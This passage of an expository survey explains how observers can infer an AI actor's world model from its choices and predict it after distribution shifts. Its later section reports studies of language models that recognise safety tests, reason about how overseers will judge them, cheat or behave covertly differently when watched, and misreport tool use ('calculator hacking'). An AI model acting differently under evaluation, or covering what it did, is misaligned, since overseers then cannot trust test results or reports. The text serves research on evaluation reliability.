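For the sticky door and a δ of 0.1, the bound is about 0.22 with five pushes (n = 11) and about 0.07 with 50 (n = 101). The actual errors were 0.1 and zero. The bound is loose because Chebyshev's inequality uses only the distribution's average and spread.

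Goal depth can make up for a lack of skill. If an actor has a δ of 0.9, it may do only a tenth as well as possible, but the error bound is still 0.07 if it meets that standard on goals of depth 901. The bound is zero for an outcome that always or never happens.

### Rare events and immediate goals

A small error can still be large compared with the probability being estimated. Suppose that the door comes off its hinges on one push in a thousand. At a depth of 101 and a δ of 0.1, the bound is about 0.005, nearly five times the true probability. A robot that bets on 50 pushes will always bet that the door stays on, because that bet wins 95% of the time, and the observer's estimate will be zero. A perfect robot would start to bet the other way only at 693 pushes, which is a goal of depth 1,387. A robot can be competent at shorter goals without knowing about such an event, so the observer can't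 count on finding it, which is a serious gap if the event is dangerous.

Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem about *myopic* actors, which pursue only goals about the next state. Even a perfect myopic actor's policy sets no limits on any individual probability. Suppose the observer asks the robot to be in the post room at the next step, and it pushes the door instead of knocking. If the robot is perfect, pushing must be at least as likely to work as knocking, but both might work almost always or almost never. If every action in the building had the same effects, any choice would be perfect, whatever the probabilities were. The method with the lights could recover a probability, rather than just a ranking of actions, because it made the robot compare the door's opening with its staying shut.

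This result also bears on the "good regulator" theorem, which Ashby and Roger Conant published in 1970. People often cite the theorem as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that the controller's policy is deterministic, which would be true even of a controller that takes the same action in every state.

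### A test on actors that fail some goals

Few real actors will meet the same standard on every goal, so Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on actors that didn't. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They trained actors on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, ten actors for each amount, and gave them goals of increasing depth. At every depth, each actor failed completely on at least some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The average errors in the recovered probabilities were nevertheless fairly small for the better-trained actors:

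| Training steps | Depth setting 10 | Depth setting 50 | Depth setting 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The error also shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the actors became able to handle deeper goals, as it does in the theorem.

However, these actors already had explicit world models. They estimated the probabilities from their training steps and planned with those estimates, although the procedure used only their choices. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from an actor's behaviour. It doesn't test whether an actor trained without a model acquires one; the evidence that it does comes from the proof.

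The procedure also seems to have recovered the actors' own estimates, including their mistakes. An actor with 10,000 training steps had seen each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. An estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03, and the error in the bottom row stops falling at about that level.

### Whose model the observer recovers

If the robot wrongly believes that the door opens on 60% of pushes, it will switch lights at about 30 out of 50, and the observer will estimate 0.6. The theorem excludes this case because it assumes that the robot is competent, and a competent robot wouldn't make such bad bets. The estimate describes the door itself only if that assumption is correct.

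Richens and colleagues also offer a second reading of the result, which assumes that the robot does well by its own model of the world, whether or not that model is accurate. The same procedure then recovers the robot's model, with the same bound. An observer who can also test the door can compare the test results with the recovered model and find out what the robot has got wrong. But this reading assumes that the robot has a model, which is what the original theorem was meant to prove.

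An observer can't easily check the assumption that the robot is competent. To know how far the robot falls short of the best possible success rate, the observer has to know that rate, which depends on the probabilities the observer is trying to learn. Watching the robot win or lose its bets would help, but anyone who watched that many pushes could estimate the probabilities directly by counting how often the door opened. The procedure is most useful when the actor has experience of a place the observer can't visit, and there the observer mostly has to assume that the actor is competent.

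The actor must also pursue the goals that it receives. A robot that wanted the observer to underestimate the door could switch to green early every time. The observer can make two simple checks. The robot shouldn't go back to red once k is well past the switching point, and the estimates for all possible results of one action should add up to 1. But a robot that bet consistently according to a false model would pass both checks.

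Even if the actor is honest and competent, the observer doesn't learn what form the actor's knowledge takes. A robot that stored the 30% and calculated each bet would give the observer the same estimate as one that looked up each light in a list, as Block's machine looks up its replies. Richens and colleagues say the theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the actor uses it to plan. Here, encoding a world model means that the policy contains enough information for somebody to rebuild the environment's dynamics.

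### Actors that randomise

The theorem assumes that an actor always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, which isn't true of a language model that samples its output. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to actors that randomise, provided that δ is less than a half. An actor with a δ of a half could toss a coin for every bet, and the observer would learn nothing.

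Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for actors that don't randomise. Written out as chains, the goal "at most 15 openings in 50 pushes, or more than 15" has 2⁵⁰ alternatives, one for each order in which the door might open or stay shut. A simpler goal has only two, such as "green and the door opens on the next push, or red and it stays shut for the next three". The sticky door has a 30% chance of opening on the next push and a 0.7³, or 34%, chance of staying shut three times in a row, so a perfect robot chooses red. If the door must stay shut four times instead, the chance falls to 24%, so the robot chooses green. From these two choices, the observer can conclude that P lies between about 0.28 and 0.32, using goals no deeper than 9.

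*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires the actor to do well on average rather than on every goal. The observer records how likely the actor is to choose red at each value of k, adds up these probabilities, subtracts a half and divides by the number of pushes. This covers actors that randomise and actors that fail some goals completely, like those in the experiment. But the guarantee is weaker. It bounds only the average error over all transitions, so an actor might know nothing about a few of them and still have a good average. Deeper goals also can't reduce the bound below the actor's average shortfall. If the actor falls short by 4% on average, the bound stays above 0.04 at any depth.

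Nayebi also points out that even a perfect world model of this kind leaves out what a different action would have done on a particular occasion. Suppose that a push and a kick each open the door half the time. It may be that both work unless the latch is down, or that each works exactly when the other would fail. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so an observer who has recovered them still can't tell whether a kick would have opened the door on an occasion when a push did not.

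### Actors that can't see everything

When part of the environment is hidden from the actor, the result depends on what the goals are about. Cifuentes proves that the observer can still recover the probabilities if the goals refer to the true state of the world, even if everything looks the same to the actor. The actor has no time limit, so a blindfolded robot, for example, can wander at random until it has bumped into the door often enough. It can achieve the goal without knowing that it has done so. The only skill it needs is working out which bet is better, which requires already knowing the probability. Cifuentes notes that the result might no longer hold if the actor had to be quick.

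If the goals refer only to what the actor can observe, a perfect actor may not need to know the hidden dynamics. Nayebi explains that the original method fails here because several hidden states may lie behind one observation, and different hidden dynamics may produce the same observations. Nayebi does prove that a competent actor's memory must distinguish between two histories if they call for clearly different bets about what the actor will observe next. For example, if the door jams for an hour after rain, a robot that bets well on whether the door will open must somehow remember whether it has rained.

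Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, assume that the observer can restart the environment, much as L\* depends on resetting a machine. By recreating the same history each time, the observer can ask many questions from the same point and recover the probabilities of the actor's observations, rather than those of the hidden states. Goyal and Yadav find that accepting restarts that leave the actor in a similar belief state, without recreating the history exactly, adds only a small error and needs exponentially fewer samples.

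### Reading the actor's estimates of value

Many systems trained by reinforcement learning store Q-values, which are estimates of the expected total reward after taking a given action in a given state. An observer who can read these estimates has more than black-box access, but doesn't have to offer the actor any bets. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) show in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* how to recover a world model from an actor's Q-values, its policy and the rewards that define its goals.

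The Q-value of an action should equal the average value of the places it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that a faulty lift takes the robot to floor 1, 2 or 3 with unknown probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. When its goal is the post room, arriving on these floors is worth 10, 6 and 2, and the robot values taking the lift at 7. Then

10p₁ + 6p₂ + 2p₃ = 7

The probabilities might be 50%, 25% and 25%, but 25%, 75% and zero would also fit. When the goal is the charging dock, the three floors are worth 2, 4 and 10. The first set makes the lift worth 4.5 and the second 3.5, so a Q-value of 4.5 rules out the second. Since the probabilities must also add up to 1, only the first set fits both goals.

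Each goal gives the observer one equation. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite environment where actions have random results, an observer generally needs as many goals as there are states. It needs fewer if each action can lead to only a few states. If every action has only one possible result, one goal is nearly always enough, because the observer only has to find the state whose value matches.

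In practice, Letcher and colleagues often needed fewer goals than their theorems require. They trained Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm, to move its tip to four positions. Its Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the world model they extracted had an error of only 0.00012. The extraction probably works despite bad Q-values because it depends on whether the values of neighbouring states are consistent with each other, which they can be even when they are all too high or too low. The researchers then used the extracted model to plan for new goals, including reaching a certain speed of rotation. The plans were nearly optimal, although the arm had never trained on a goal involving speed.

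In another simulation, where a car had to build up momentum to climb a hill, Letcher and colleagues trained one actor on goals about position and another on goals about speed. The models they extracted from the two were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that actors with very different aims can encode similar models. That may be right, but the extraction method could also have introduced the same error into both. The simulations were small, and the method applies only to actors that learn Q-values.

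### What a single goal reveals

Often an observer can't change an actor's goal and sees it pursue only one. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much the observer can learn in this case. They consider an actor that perfectly maximises a single reward, chooses each action based only on the current state and doesn't randomise. The observer knows the reward but not the environment, and initially treats every possible set of probabilities for the environment as equally likely.

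With S states and A actions, there are A^S possible policies, since the actor chooses one of A actions in each state. Each policy is the best one in an equal share of the possible environments. To see why, take an environment where one policy is best and swap the effects of the actions wherever a second policy would choose differently. The second policy is then the best one. Learning the actor's policy therefore reduces the possibilities by a factor of A^S, which amounts to

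S × log₂ A bits

where each bit halves the possibilities. It makes no difference which reward the actor maximises, as long as some states are worth more than others.

In an environment the size of the one in Richens and colleagues' experiment, with 20 states and 5 actions, the actor's policy gives an observer about 46 bits of information about the environment. No policy of this kind could reveal more, because it consists of one choice among five actions in each of 20 states. Describing such an environment takes 1,900 separate probabilities if any state can follow any other, so the observer gets about one-fortieth of a bit for each. To learn more from a perfect actor of this kind, an observer would have to give it another goal and see what it did differently. Harwood and colleagues have not yet extended the calculation to imperfect actors or to actors with memory.

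## Predicting the actor in situations not yet observed

An observer who has worked out the delivery robot's view of the post-room door may still not know what the robot will do when something in the building changes. A *shift* is a difference between the situations in which an observer saw the actor and those in which the actor will act. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer with perfect records from before a shift can predict after it. Their observer knows the actor's one goal and has seen what followed each of the actor's choices, but it can't give the actor new goals, as the observer with the two lights could.

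### Causal models and grounding

Suppose the robot is faster on days when the post-room door is open. The open door may save it time. Or wet weather may make the door stick shut and also make the floors slippery, which slows the robot. The records so far would look the same in both cases, but wedging the door open would make the robot faster only in the first.

A *structural causal model* expresses this kind of difference in equations. Each variable has an equation that calculates it from other variables and hidden factors, such as the damp in the wood. An *intervention*, such as wedging the door, replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged.

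Bellot and colleagues assume that the actor behaves as if it had a model of this kind and chose the option with the highest expected value of some outcome Y, which lies between 0 and 1. They make no claim about how the actor works inside. They also assume *grounding*, meaning that for each option, the probabilities in the actor's model match the real ones for everything the observer records. Long trial-and-error training in one environment could produce a grounded actor, but that actor could still be wrong about causes, since both explanations of the robot's good days fit the same records.

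The observer needs records in which the actor tried every option in every kind of situation. If the actor never varied its choices, those records would have gaps, even for the environment where the observer watched it.

### A treatment choice that the records leave open

The main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Y is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Blood pressure, Z, can also be 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart:

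| Type | Z | With treatment 0 | With treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no recovery | recovery |
| 2 | 0 | no recovery | recovery |
| 3 | 0 | recovery | no recovery |
| 4 | 1 | recovery | recovery |
| 5 | 0 | no recovery | no recovery |

Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. A grounded AI knows this and prefers treatment 1, and an observer with the records can predict this preference.

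The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets Z to 1 for everybody. What the AI will choose depends on what it believes the drug does to each type. Here are two models it might have:

| Type | Model A, treatment 0 | Model A, treatment 1 | Model B, treatment 0 | Model B, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes | no |
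| 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Recovery rate | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Without the second drug, both models reproduce the first table exactly, so the hospital's records fit both equally well. With the drug, an AI that has model A chooses treatment 1, and an AI that has model B chooses treatment 0.

The models make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, because those patients already had a Z of 1 and the drug changes nothing for them. The predictions differ for types 2, 3 and 5, because nobody has seen those patients with a Z of 1. The observer can't identify the types but can see from the records that types 2, 3 and 5 together make up 60% of patients, which is enough to work out the full range of possibilities.

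Treatment 0 cures half of the patients whose Z is naturally 1, who make up 20% of all patients. If it cures none of the others once they take the drug, its recovery rate will be 0.2, and if it cures all of them, 0.8. Treatment 1 cures everyone whose Z is naturally 1, or 40% of all patients, so its rate will be between 0.4 and 1. The AI's *preference gap* for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is the difference between the two rates it expects, and the gap is smallest when treatment 1 does as badly as possible and treatment 0 as well as possible:

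0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4

The smallest gap for treatment 0 over treatment 1 is

0.2 − 1 = −0.8

The observer can rule out a treatment only if the gap in favour of the other one is above zero in every model that fits the records. Neither gap has a minimum above zero across these models, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The records still narrow the range of possible gaps, since without them both minimums would be −1.

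Bellot and colleagues prove that these bounds are exact. Whenever the minimum isn't positive, there are two models that fit all the records but lead to different choices, so a better analysis of the same data wouldn't help. Their general theorem also covers an AI that knows some facts about the patient before it chooses.

The example also shows how much evidence the observer would need. Let p be the share of patients whose Z is naturally 1, and let a₁ and a₀ be the recovery rates among them with treatments 1 and 0. The observer can rule out treatment 0 if

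p(a₁ − a₀) > 1 − p

Here a₁ is 1 and a₀ is 0.5, so p would have to be more than two-thirds, but it is only 0.4. Even if treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 never did, p would have to be more than half. In this simple case, the records alone can't rule anything out if most of the recorded situations differ from the new one in the respect that matters.

### More environments, or less information about the shift

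An observer who has seen the actor in several environments can predict it better. Suppose the new patients will all have a Z of 1 and a low-salt diet. In the first hospital, only 20% of patients meet both conditions. In a second hospital, everybody takes the drug and half of the patients have a low-salt diet. With data from the first hospital, the observer has to guess for 80% of patients, and with data from the second, for only 50%. Bellot and colleagues show that the observer can combine the best lower limit for one treatment with the best upper limit for the other, even if they come from different hospitals, provided that the AI is grounded in both hospitals.

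With enough interventions, the observer can recover the causal model itself. Levine explains a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that learn which intervention is in force and do well under all of them. In the simplest illustration, a hidden variable decides which of two treatments works. The agent believes that treatment A works for a share p of patients and treatment B for the rest, but the observer doesn't know p. The observer tells the agent that an intervention has made A work for a share q of all patients, chosen at random. A now works for q + (1 − q)p of patients, and the agent will switch from B to A when this reaches half. If it switches when q reaches 0.2, the observer can solve 0.2 + 0.8p = 0.5 and conclude that p is 0.375. The medical AI's observer can't do this, because it has never seen the AI respond to an intervention on Z.

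Knowledge about causes helps too. If the AI knew that blood pressure was unrelated to the hidden differences between patients, it would expect everybody on the second drug to respond like the patients whose Z was already 1. It would then expect treatment 1 to work every time and treatment 0 to work half the time. The observer could predict its choice, but only if the observer knew that the AI held this belief about blood pressure.

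The observer may also know less about the shift. Suppose the hospital wants to use the AI for older patients, 90% of whom have a Z of 1, compared with 40% before, and nobody knows why the share is higher. Bellot and colleagues calculate that, for a patient with a Z of 1, the two minimums are at least −0.55 and −1. These are worse than the original −0.4 and −0.8, even though the AI has often seen patients with a Z of 1. The reason is that the older patients may have a Z of 1 for different reasons, so they may be different types.

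In the extreme case, the AI learns only that the causes of Z have changed. Both minimums are then −1, whatever the records contain. The AI could interpret the news in any way, so the observer can't rule out any choice, however long it watched beforehand.

### Beliefs about fairness and harm

The observer might also want to know whether the AI believes its decisions are fair. On one definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have turned out equally well had that person belonged to another group. Suppose a treatment works for 70% of women. The AI's *counterfactual fairness gap* is the share of women who, in its model, would have recovered had they been men, minus 0.7. The records fit a model in which all of them would have recovered, for a gap of 0.3, but also one in which none would have, for a gap of −0.7.

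Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour never narrows this range. The range always includes zero, so no behaviour can show that the AI thinks its decisions are unfair. It is also always 1 wide, so no behaviour can show that the AI thinks they are even roughly fair. Behaviour does put some limits on a different measure, direct discrimination, which compares the results if everyone belonged to one group with the results if everyone belonged to the other, with their other circumstances unchanged.

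Beliefs about harm are easier to pin down. On the definition that Bellot and colleagues use, a treatment harms a patient who would have recovered with the alternative but doesn't recover with this one. Among the original patients, treatment 0 works for 40% and treatment 1 fails for 40%. In the AI's model, treatment 1 can therefore harm at most 40% of patients, and possibly none. Treatment 0 must harm at least 20%, because treatment 1 works for 20% more patients, and at most 60%. The true figures in the first table are 20% and 40%. (The formula printed in the paper gives the share of patients for whom both treatments would work. The figures here follow from its definition of harm.)

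The hospital has given both treatments to comparable patients, which limits how the two results can overlap, but it has no records of what would have happened to a woman had she been a man.

### When the actor pursues a proxy

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the AI's goal. In practice, the stated goal may be recovery as measured by a blood test (Y), while the AI pursues its own idea of health (Y\*). Without an assumption about how Y and Y\* are related, the observer could predict nothing. Bellot and colleagues therefore assume that when the blood test indicates recovery, the AI counts the patient as healthy with probability at least α.

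At an α of 0.9, the AI counts treatment 1 as a success for at least 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 of patients on the second drug. Treatment 0 might be a success for all of them, because the assumption doesn't prevent the AI from counting patients as healthy when the blood test says otherwise. The smallest preference gap for treatment 1 is therefore

0.36 − 1 = −0.64

and the smallest gap for treatment 0 is 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82. At an α of 0, both are −1, and the records are useless.

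Even when α is 1, the first figure is only −0.6, compared with −0.4 when the AI pursues the stated goal. To improve on this, an observer has to know how the AI judges the failures as well as the successes. But the observer only needs to know how the two goals are related among the recorded patients, because the bounds already allow for any relation between them after the shift.

### From testing to use

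The same reasoning applies when a language model moves from safety tests to ordinary use. Here Z is whether the model classifies a situation as a test. If Z affects the model's behavior, the test results show how it behaves at one value of Z, and the developer needs to predict how it will behave at the other.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how well OpenAI's GPT-5.2 distinguishes tests from real use. They gave records of the model's work to a fresh copy and asked it which of the two each record came from. They also had a monitor search the model's original reasoning for statements that it was being tested, and for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how overseers will judge the work.

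| GPT-5.2 | Alignment tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled a test by a fresh copy | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning states that this is a test of alignment | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 62–76% | 0.12% |

The fresh copy relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Many of its mistakes about real use involved people who were testing the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

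If GPT-5.2 classified the test situations the same way while working as it did when asked, it would have taken at most 1.1% of them for real use. This share is p in the formula for the medical example. With a p of 0.011, the smallest preference gap is at most 0.011 − 0.989, or about −0.98, so in the worst case the tests rule out almost nothing. But the ability to spot tests when asked doesn't prove that the model considers whether it is being tested when it isn't asked, or that it would act differently if it did.

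An observer who relies on what models write will miss many cases in which they recognise a test. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could identify tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with 3,000 samples each. For every model, more than 93.9% of the samples contained no sign of evaluation awareness, although the models' activations clearly separated test prompts from real ones. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

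Models also seem to be recognising tests more often. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 used tools that read the model's internals to look for cases in which the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that 43% of the transcripts met this standard, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Readers therefore can't tell whether the test results make the model look better or worse than it is.

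Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study of six models by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI. They compared a test of whether coding agents respect warnings with similar situations from real use. All six models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, even though their reasoning mentioned being tested in 57–84% of the test cases and only 5–24% of the real ones.

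Whether the models respected warnings seems to have depended on what they thought the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it respected them 61% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in text, it respected warnings 23% of the time, presumably because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between days with the door open and days with it shut, because the models may have guessed correctly in the easier cases, where they would have respected the warnings anyway. Infobae reports that Hsu and Arnesen could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

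An observer can avoid that weakness by changing what the model believes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell from 57% to 53%. peralice tested one line in one task and calls the work very tentative, but anyone with black-box access could repeat it.

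Researchers with access to a model's reasoning can edit it and observe how the model's behaviour changes. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo Research describes deleting a model's remarks about being tested, which made covert behaviour more common, and inserting such remarks, which made it less common. Both effects were partial. One explanation is that the model still recognises the test after the remarks are deleted. But in other experiments, eight models with public weights gave almost the same answers on four benchmarks of safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinion, whether or not their reasoning mentioned a test.

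*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to add optional notes about data types to its Python code during tests but not in real use. When the notes appear and the model's reasoning doesn't mention a test, an observer can tell that the model recognised the test without saying so. No released model has such a marker, so this method is useful for checking other ways of detecting recognition.

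These results resemble the case where an AI learns that something has changed but the observer doesn't know how the AI will interpret the change. Moving from testing to use made OpenAI's models respect warnings more often, but the line about a benchmark suggests that Fable 5.2 might cheat more outside tests than in them. The size of the effect differs between models, and even its direction depends on the task.

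### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

The bounds cover every model that fits the records, however far-fetched. An observer with some idea of which models are likely can say more. In the medical example, suppose the observer thinks that each of the three untested types is as likely as not to respond to each treatment when Z is 1. The chance is then 66% that the AI prefers treatment 1, 11% that it prefers treatment 0 and 23% that it is indifferent. Bellot and colleagues mention work by Yoshua Bengio and others that uses probabilities in this way, and accept that not doing so may be a limitation of their own results.

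Such estimates are more useful than the bounds for everyday predictions. They are less reassuring when a wrong prediction could do serious harm, because they depend on the observer's starting assumptions. Also, if a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes the tests, the final model is more likely to behave well only in tests.

Real actors don't maximise anything exactly. Bellot and colleagues allow for this by supposing that the AI reliably avoids a treatment only if the other is better by more than some margin λ. This makes prediction harder. With a λ of 0.1, the share of patients with a natural Z of 1 would have to exceed 73%, instead of 67%, before the observer could rule out treatment 0. Errors in the AI's beliefs also make prediction harder. If its probabilities can be wrong by up to 0.1, the two minimums fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88.

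But some actors that don't maximise are easier to predict. A robot that always turns left at the junction will still turn left after the door changes, whatever it believes about the door. A model that has learned never to take a certain kind of action, even when doing so would serve its goal, may be similarly predictable. Fable 5.1 cheated about as often with the extra line as without it, so an observer could have predicted its behaviour under that shift quite well from the original records.

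The observer could also ask the actor what it would do. Bellot and colleagues don't use such answers because they may not match what the actor then does. In the AISI replay, the answers often didn't match the actor's behavior.

The most promising way to narrow the range may be to use experience with similar actors, which the theorems leave out. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a new model's benchmark scores from those of older models and a few of its own. With data from 34 older models, the typical error for GPT-4.1 was 7.3 points when one of its scores was known and 2.4 points when ten were. But these scores measure ability, and two equally able models may have different goals.

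Williams and colleagues tried to predict a new model's misbehaviour by taking real conversations with an earlier model, cutting each one off after a message from the user and having the new model write the next reply. This put the new model in the kind of situation it would meet in use, with few signs that it was being tested. On all three measures in the table above, GPT-5.2's rates in these simulations were within a factor of 2.6 of its rates in real use.

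The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The simulations correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time for kinds whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. For the kinds that OpenAI also tested with difficult prompts, the simulations were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the test.

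For GPT-5.4, however, the simulations were no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. This supports the objection, because it means a model's predecessor is often a good guide. But the predecessor is least helpful when something changes. GPT-5.1, for example, introduced a habit that no earlier model had shown, called calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser to do a sum and then behaved as if it had searched for information. The simulations would have revealed this habit before release, but for GPT-5.4 they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2.

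Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the real system, and estimate that without them the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Such differences are hard to avoid when a model uses tools, because another program has to imitate the tools' responses. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that inconsistencies in those responses can let the model detect that it is in a simulation, and that newer models are better at noticing them. It also reports that models that did better in the test of respecting warnings tended to do better in real use. A developer could therefore use the test to compare models, even though it got all six rates wrong.

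Outsiders can make such predictions from public data, but less accurately. When Williams and colleagues repeated their predictions with a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Neither version is much use for very rare failures. As with the 3/n bound, we can learn little from a million simulated conversations about a failure that happens once in ten million. Williams and colleagues also caution that the method worked between fairly similar models and may not work for one with substantially new abilities or tools.

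## When the actor studied is oneself

An agent that studies itself seems to have an advantage over any outsider, because it makes the choices it describes. Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about how large this advantage is for people. Many of their arguments reappear in recent experiments that compare a language model's descriptions of itself with what another model can infer about it.

### What people know about themselves

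In *Self-Perception Theory* (1972), the psychologist Daryl Bem argued that people learn about their own attitudes and emotions partly by watching what they do. When internal signals are weak or ambiguous, they have to rely on the same evidence as an outside observer. Bem drew on an experiment in which Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students to tell the next participant that a dull task was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, students paid $1 later rated the task 1.35 on average, while those paid $20 rated it −0.05. Bem described one student's situation to people who hadn't taken part and asked them to guess the student's rating. They also guessed higher ratings for $1 than for $20, presumably because someone who praises a task for so little money probably likes it. Bem thought the students had drawn the same conclusion about themselves. The match doesn't prove this, since different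 processes can produce the same answers.

In an experiment described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices with general beliefs about why anyone would choose something, which outsiders have too. They accepted that people know many other things about themselves that outsiders don't, such as what they are paying attention to and what they plan to do.

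Philosophers disagree about how people know their own thoughts. Peter Carruthers, in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), argues that people work out what they themselves think with the same faculty they use to work out what others think. They have more evidence about themselves, such as inner speech and mental images, but they still have to interpret it. David Armstrong and William Lycan defended the opposing *inner-sense* view, that a separate mechanism scans a person's own mental states directly.

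The stockings result is compatible with both views, because the mechanism might detect current states but not their causes. Carruthers also discusses patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. An experimenter shows the instruction "walk" only to the right hemisphere, and the patient gets up. When asked why, the patient answers using the left hemisphere, which controls speech. He might say that he is going to get a drink, as readily as if he had really had that intention. A defender of inner sense can reply that the operation cut the mechanism off from what it normally detects, and that interpretation filled the gap. Both sides therefore accept that people sometimes interpret themselves without noticing, but they disagree about whether people ever know their own thoughts in another way.

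### An agent that defeats its own predictions

Logic sets some limits on self-knowledge that have nothing to do with psychology. Suppose that the delivery robot has to predict its next turn, and that its program then makes it turn the other way. If we write 0 for left and 1 for right, a prediction p leads to the turn

t = 1 − p

and neither 0 nor 1 makes t equal to p. The visitor in the corridor has no such trouble. If the robot's prediction appears on its screen, the visitor can simply expect the opposite. Here the outsider can make a correct prediction that the robot can't.

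The problem often disappears if the robot may answer with a probability. Suppose that when it gives a right turn probability p, it turns right with probability 0.9 − 0.6p. Then a prediction of 0.5625 is correct. If the probability of the turn, f(p), changes continuously with p, at least one correct prediction always exists, because f(p) − p can't be negative when p is 0 or positive when p is 1, so it must be zero somewhere. But a robot that switches abruptly from always turning right to always turning left when p reaches a half has no correct prediction.

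Thomas Breuer's *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995) argues that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. In the simplest case, this follows from counting. Suppose a robot's memory has M possible states and everything else in the building has R. Together they have M × R states, but the robot has to record its conclusion in its memory, which can hold only M different conclusions. If R is more than 1, some different states of the whole building must leave the same record. An outside observer with a large enough memory doesn't face this limit.

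Neither result rules out much in practice. A robot doesn't need to know the position of every bolt in the building to predict its route. A prediction can make itself false only if it affects the behaviour it predicts, and it usually can't, because researchers usually ask a language model in one conversation what it would do in another. Training is an exception. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) trained four models on records of their own behaviour. This improved some of the models' predictions about themselves, but it also changed their behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they behaved before the training.

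### Three claims about a self-report

Suppose the robot's screen shows "battery low". We might claim only that the message is accurate. A robot that showed it at four o'clock every afternoon could be right nearly every day, and a visitor with a watch could be just as accurate. We might also claim that the robot has privileged access to its battery level, for example through a voltage sensor that the visitor can't read. The strongest claim is that the message rests on a representation of the robot's own state. A wire that turns the message on below 11 volts would give the robot privileged access without such a representation. A robot that stored its battery level as a fact about itself, and could use that fact to plan a shorter round, would be a better candidate for having one.

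*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) compares the strongest claim about introspection to reflection in programming languages, where a program can inspect its own values as well as use them. A language model always uses its activations to produce its answers, including answers about itself, but this doesn't show whether it also represents them as its own states.

### Predicting one's own answers

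In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behavior better than another model can. The questions were about single answers. For instance, given a list of animals, the model had to give the second letter of the name it would have chosen next, without first reasoning in writing.

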